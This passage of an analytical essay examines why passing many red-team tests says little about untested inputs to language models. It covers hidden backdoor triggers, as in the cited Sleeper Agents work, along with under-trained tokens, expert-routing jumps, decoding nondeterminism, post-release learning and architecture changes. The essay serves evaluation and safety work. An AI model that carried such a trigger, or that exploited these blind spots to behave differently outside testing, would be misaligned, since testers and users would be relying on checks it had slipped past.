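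The same is true of any rare failure, however its inputs are arranged. A failing input has at most $n$ neighbours that pass, and each such pair adds one to the sensitivity of both inputs, so a failure rate of $\mu$ gives an average sensitivity of at most $2n\mu$. The 10,000 clean tests bound $\mu$ at 0.03 per cent, which bounds the average sensitivity at 0.012. The failure sets that are still plausible after the tests all have low sensitivity, so the bias can do little to narrow them down further.

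Other measures of simplicity distinguish better between these functions. Describing 300 randomly scattered failing inputs takes a long list, so a network biased toward functions with short descriptions is unlikely to learn that pattern. The trigger "all bits are 1" has a very short description. It is also simple as a decision tree, which needs 21 paths for this trigger and more than a million for parity. A general bias toward simple functions therefore makes scattered failures less likely but does little to exclude a trigger with a simple rule.

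Tests that vary an input at random don't help either. If each bit flips independently with probability $p$, the output changes with probability at most $p\,s(f)$, according to a standard result that Peters and colleagues use. When $p$ is 1 per cent, the output of the system with the trigger changes in fewer than one trial in 2.6 million, compared with about one in six for parity. So a system can be extremely stable on average and still have an input at which any single flip reverses its behaviour.

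The newest theory doesn't exclude the system with the trigger either. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that once inputs are long enough, almost every transformer with random weights has many inputs at which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. At those lengths, almost none of these transformers compute a function that has no such inputs, such as parity or the function that copies the first bit. The system with the trigger does have such inputs, since all but 21 of its inputs are of this kind.

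Kövér and colleagues also prove a result that does cover triggers, for transformers whose layer normalisation includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. On long enough inputs, such a transformer can compute a function with a fixed margin only if the answer is the same for every input. But for a typical constant of $10^{-5}$ and 32 layers, ignoring the other factors in the bound, the result rules nothing out until the input is longer than about $10^{160}$ symbols. In practice transformers do learn triggers, as Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* by training models to have them.

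Real language models depend heavily on a few parts of their input. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) measured the influence of each of 256 tokens on the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. Between five and ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they accounted for at least half. A tester who changes one token at random will usually pick one that matters little, and may conclude that the model is more stable than it is.

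### Attention has no fixed limit on its slope

Evidence about what networks tend to learn would matter less if their design guaranteed smoothness, but the attention layers in a standard transformer prevent that guarantee. An attention layer updates each token's list of numbers by taking a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights depend on dot products, which multiply two tokens' numbers in pairs and add up the results.

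A simplified case with one number per token shows the problem. Half of the other tokens have the value $r$, the other half have $-r$, and the token that the layer is updating has the value $x$. Leaving out this token's own contribution, and with all the layer's parameters set to 1, the new value is

$$r\,\frac{e^{rx}-e^{-rx}}{e^{rx}+e^{-rx}} = r\tanh(rx).$$

The slope at $x = 0$ is $r^2$, so it is 100 when $r$ is 10 and a million when $r$ is 1,000. No single number bounds the slope for all inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves this for dot-product attention in general.

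*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) objects that this hardly matters in practice, because real inputs come from a finite set and so have a limited size, which means a bound exists. But the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the bound grows with the length of the sequence and the size of the input. It can easily be too large for testers to infer anything from it about the next prompt. Without a useful guarantee, testers have to measure how smooth the model is near ordinary prompts, though it may still be smooth there.

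A modest design change can restore a fixed limit. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) reports that attention has such a limit if the weights depend on the squared distance between tokens instead of their dot product. Two models could therefore pass the same tests and seem much alike to users, even though a tester could apply the margin argument to the attention layers of only one of them.

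### Rare tokens and switches between experts

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary hardly appear in its training data, because developers usually choose the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that the model never learns a meaningful representation of such a token and may respond to it erratically. The smoothness assumption therefore doesn't hold for these tokens, and good behaviour on familiar tokens is little evidence of how the model will respond to them.

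Testers can deal with this weakness more easily than with most, because the vocabulary is a finite list. Ten prompts for each of 100,000 tokens would be a million tests. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents a way to find under-trained tokens automatically, which would shorten the list. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined three models that write code. In StarCoder2, 44 per cent of the under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them, while in CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder most were non-Latin words or characters. A red team that wrote only in plain English would have missed nearly all of them.

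Many large models use mixture-of-experts layers, which are a different source of sudden changes. Each of these layers has several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last selected place, a tiny change to the input can replace one with the other. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the layer's output is smooth while the same experts stay active, but jumps when the selection changes.

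A mixture-of-experts model resembles a decision tree, since its choices of experts divide the inputs into a finite number of cells, but there are far too many cells to check. If each of 32 layers uses two of eight experts, there are 28 possible pairs per layer and up to $28^{32}$, or about $2 \times 10^{46}$, routes for a single token.

Tran Huu and colleagues also estimated how much of the input space is close to a jump. In a ball of radius $R$, the share within a distance $\epsilon$ of a two-way tie is proportional to $\epsilon/R$, and ties among more experts are rarer still. The share also grows with the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, about 5 per cent of the ball's volume is within $R/1000$ of a single boundary through its centre, and a layer with many experts has many such boundaries. The researchers proposed bringing in the competing experts gradually near a tie. This removed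 the jumps and improved performance in their experiments.

The harm from switching experts depends on how different they are. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) finds that specialised experts do well when the router chooses correctly but can make results worse when it doesn't. *FaceMoE* (2026) tests a face-recognition model with three experts, and deliberately switching them lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 69.7 per cent.

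*FaceMoE* also reports that routing stayed stable under adversarial changes to the images, on the grounds that each expert still received about a third of the tokens. This is weak evidence, because those totals could stay the same even if many tokens had moved from one expert to another.

### Long reasoning and tools

A language model generates each token based on the tokens before it, so a small difference early in a reply can change everything after it. Even a rounding error can cause such a difference. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares the outputs of models that always chose the most likely token and stored their numbers in one of two 16-bit formats. Between 30 and 64 per cent of the outputs differed between the formats.

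In the study, the share of replies that diverged stayed about the same when the limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens and the mathematics problems were harder. If each token had a 0.2 per cent chance of changing, the share would be 40 per cent for replies with 256 tokens and 87 per cent for replies with 1,024. Divergence depended more on how often the two leading tokens were almost equally likely to come next. Length alone is therefore a poor measure of how unstable a model is, at least up to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. A reply that diverges can also be just as safe as the original.

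Switching off random sampling doesn't make a test repeatable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's accuracy on the same questions varied by more than ten percentage points between supposedly identical runs. One cause is that servers process several users' requests together, which can change how the model's calculations are rounded.

Written reasoning also weakens the bias against sensitive functions. A transformer has difficulty computing the parity of a long string in one step, but it can write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step depends on only the previous answer and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that transformers working this way avoided the brittle solutions, even on inputs of about 300 bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) also describes written reasoning as the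 way for transformers to handle sensitive functions on long inputs. Experiments on transformers that answer in one step may therefore overstate how smooth a reasoning model is.

When an agent uses tools, a small difference in text can have a large effect. If the agent leaves one folder name out of a command, it may delete a whole project instead of a temporary file. The computer then returns a different response, and the agent continues from there. A test that finds no failure therefore covers the sequence of events that occurred in it, but similar instructions may lead to a very different sequence.

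### Systems that change after the test

If a system remembers earlier conversations, its behaviour depends on what it has stored as well as the current prompt. Even ten remembered yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible states, and testers who always start with an empty memory try only one of them. In principle, testers can solve this by treating the memory as part of the input. The sampling bound then holds, as long as the test distribution includes the memories that real users will create.

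Learning after release is a harder problem because, like retraining, it means the clean test results apply to an earlier system. Updates that improve a model on new data can also damage what it learned before, which researchers call forgetting. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied this with Bosch data, using models that predict machine maintenance across 25 product configurations over five years. Methods designed to limit forgetting cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives. Developers can therefore reduce forgetting, but a model could still forget safe behaviour.

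To keep the bound of 0.03 per cent for a model that learns every day, testers would need 10,000 fresh clean results a day, or 3.65 million a year. Otherwise they have to assume that each update changes the model little, which is a kind of smoothness over time. An outside tester may not know about an update. *Stochastic CHAOS* warns that providers may silently replace the model behind an unchanged name.

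### Whether experience carries over to a new architecture

Most experience of red-teaming language models comes from transformers that generate one token at a time, but developers already offer alternatives. Diffusion language models generate many parts of a reply at once and refine them over several rounds. State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a running summary of the text so far, and hybrids such as Jamba and Nemotron use both attention and a running summary.

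The optimistic view is that a model's failures come mainly from its training data and safety training, which developers can reuse with a new architecture. Some evidence supports this. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports that the same jailbreaks worked on ordinary language models and on diffusion models. *A2D* (2025) used attacks from HarmBench on three diffusion models, so the tests carry over too. And if most kinds of network are biased towards simple functions, a new kind probably will be as well.

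Some weaknesses, however, are specific to an architecture. *CLASP* (2026), which proposes a defence for hybrid models, reports that models with state-space layers have vulnerabilities that pure transformers don't share. Models that perform similarly on ordinary inputs can also differ greatly in smoothness. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) compares a Mamba model with a transformer on financial data. Both had an average squared error of about 0.0018 on unaltered inputs. After adversarial changes of the same size, the error was 0.031 for Mamba and 0.003 for the transformer. The study draws no conclusion about which architecture is more robust, because neither model could usefully predict returns. But the results on unaltered inputs alone would have given a tester no reason to expect a ninefold difference.

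The jailbreak result is also weaker support for the optimistic view than it seems. It shows that old failures can reappear in a new architecture, which is a good reason to reuse old attacks, but it doesn't rule out failures unique to the new one. If every attack in an old collection fails against a new kind of model, the model may be safe, or the attacks may depend on features the model lacks.

The bound from random sampling stays the same when the architecture changes, because it doesn't depend on the architecture. Conclusions about untested inputs need new evidence. Testers would have to measure again how consistently the new model treats paraphrases and how often their search finds failures planted in models of the new type.
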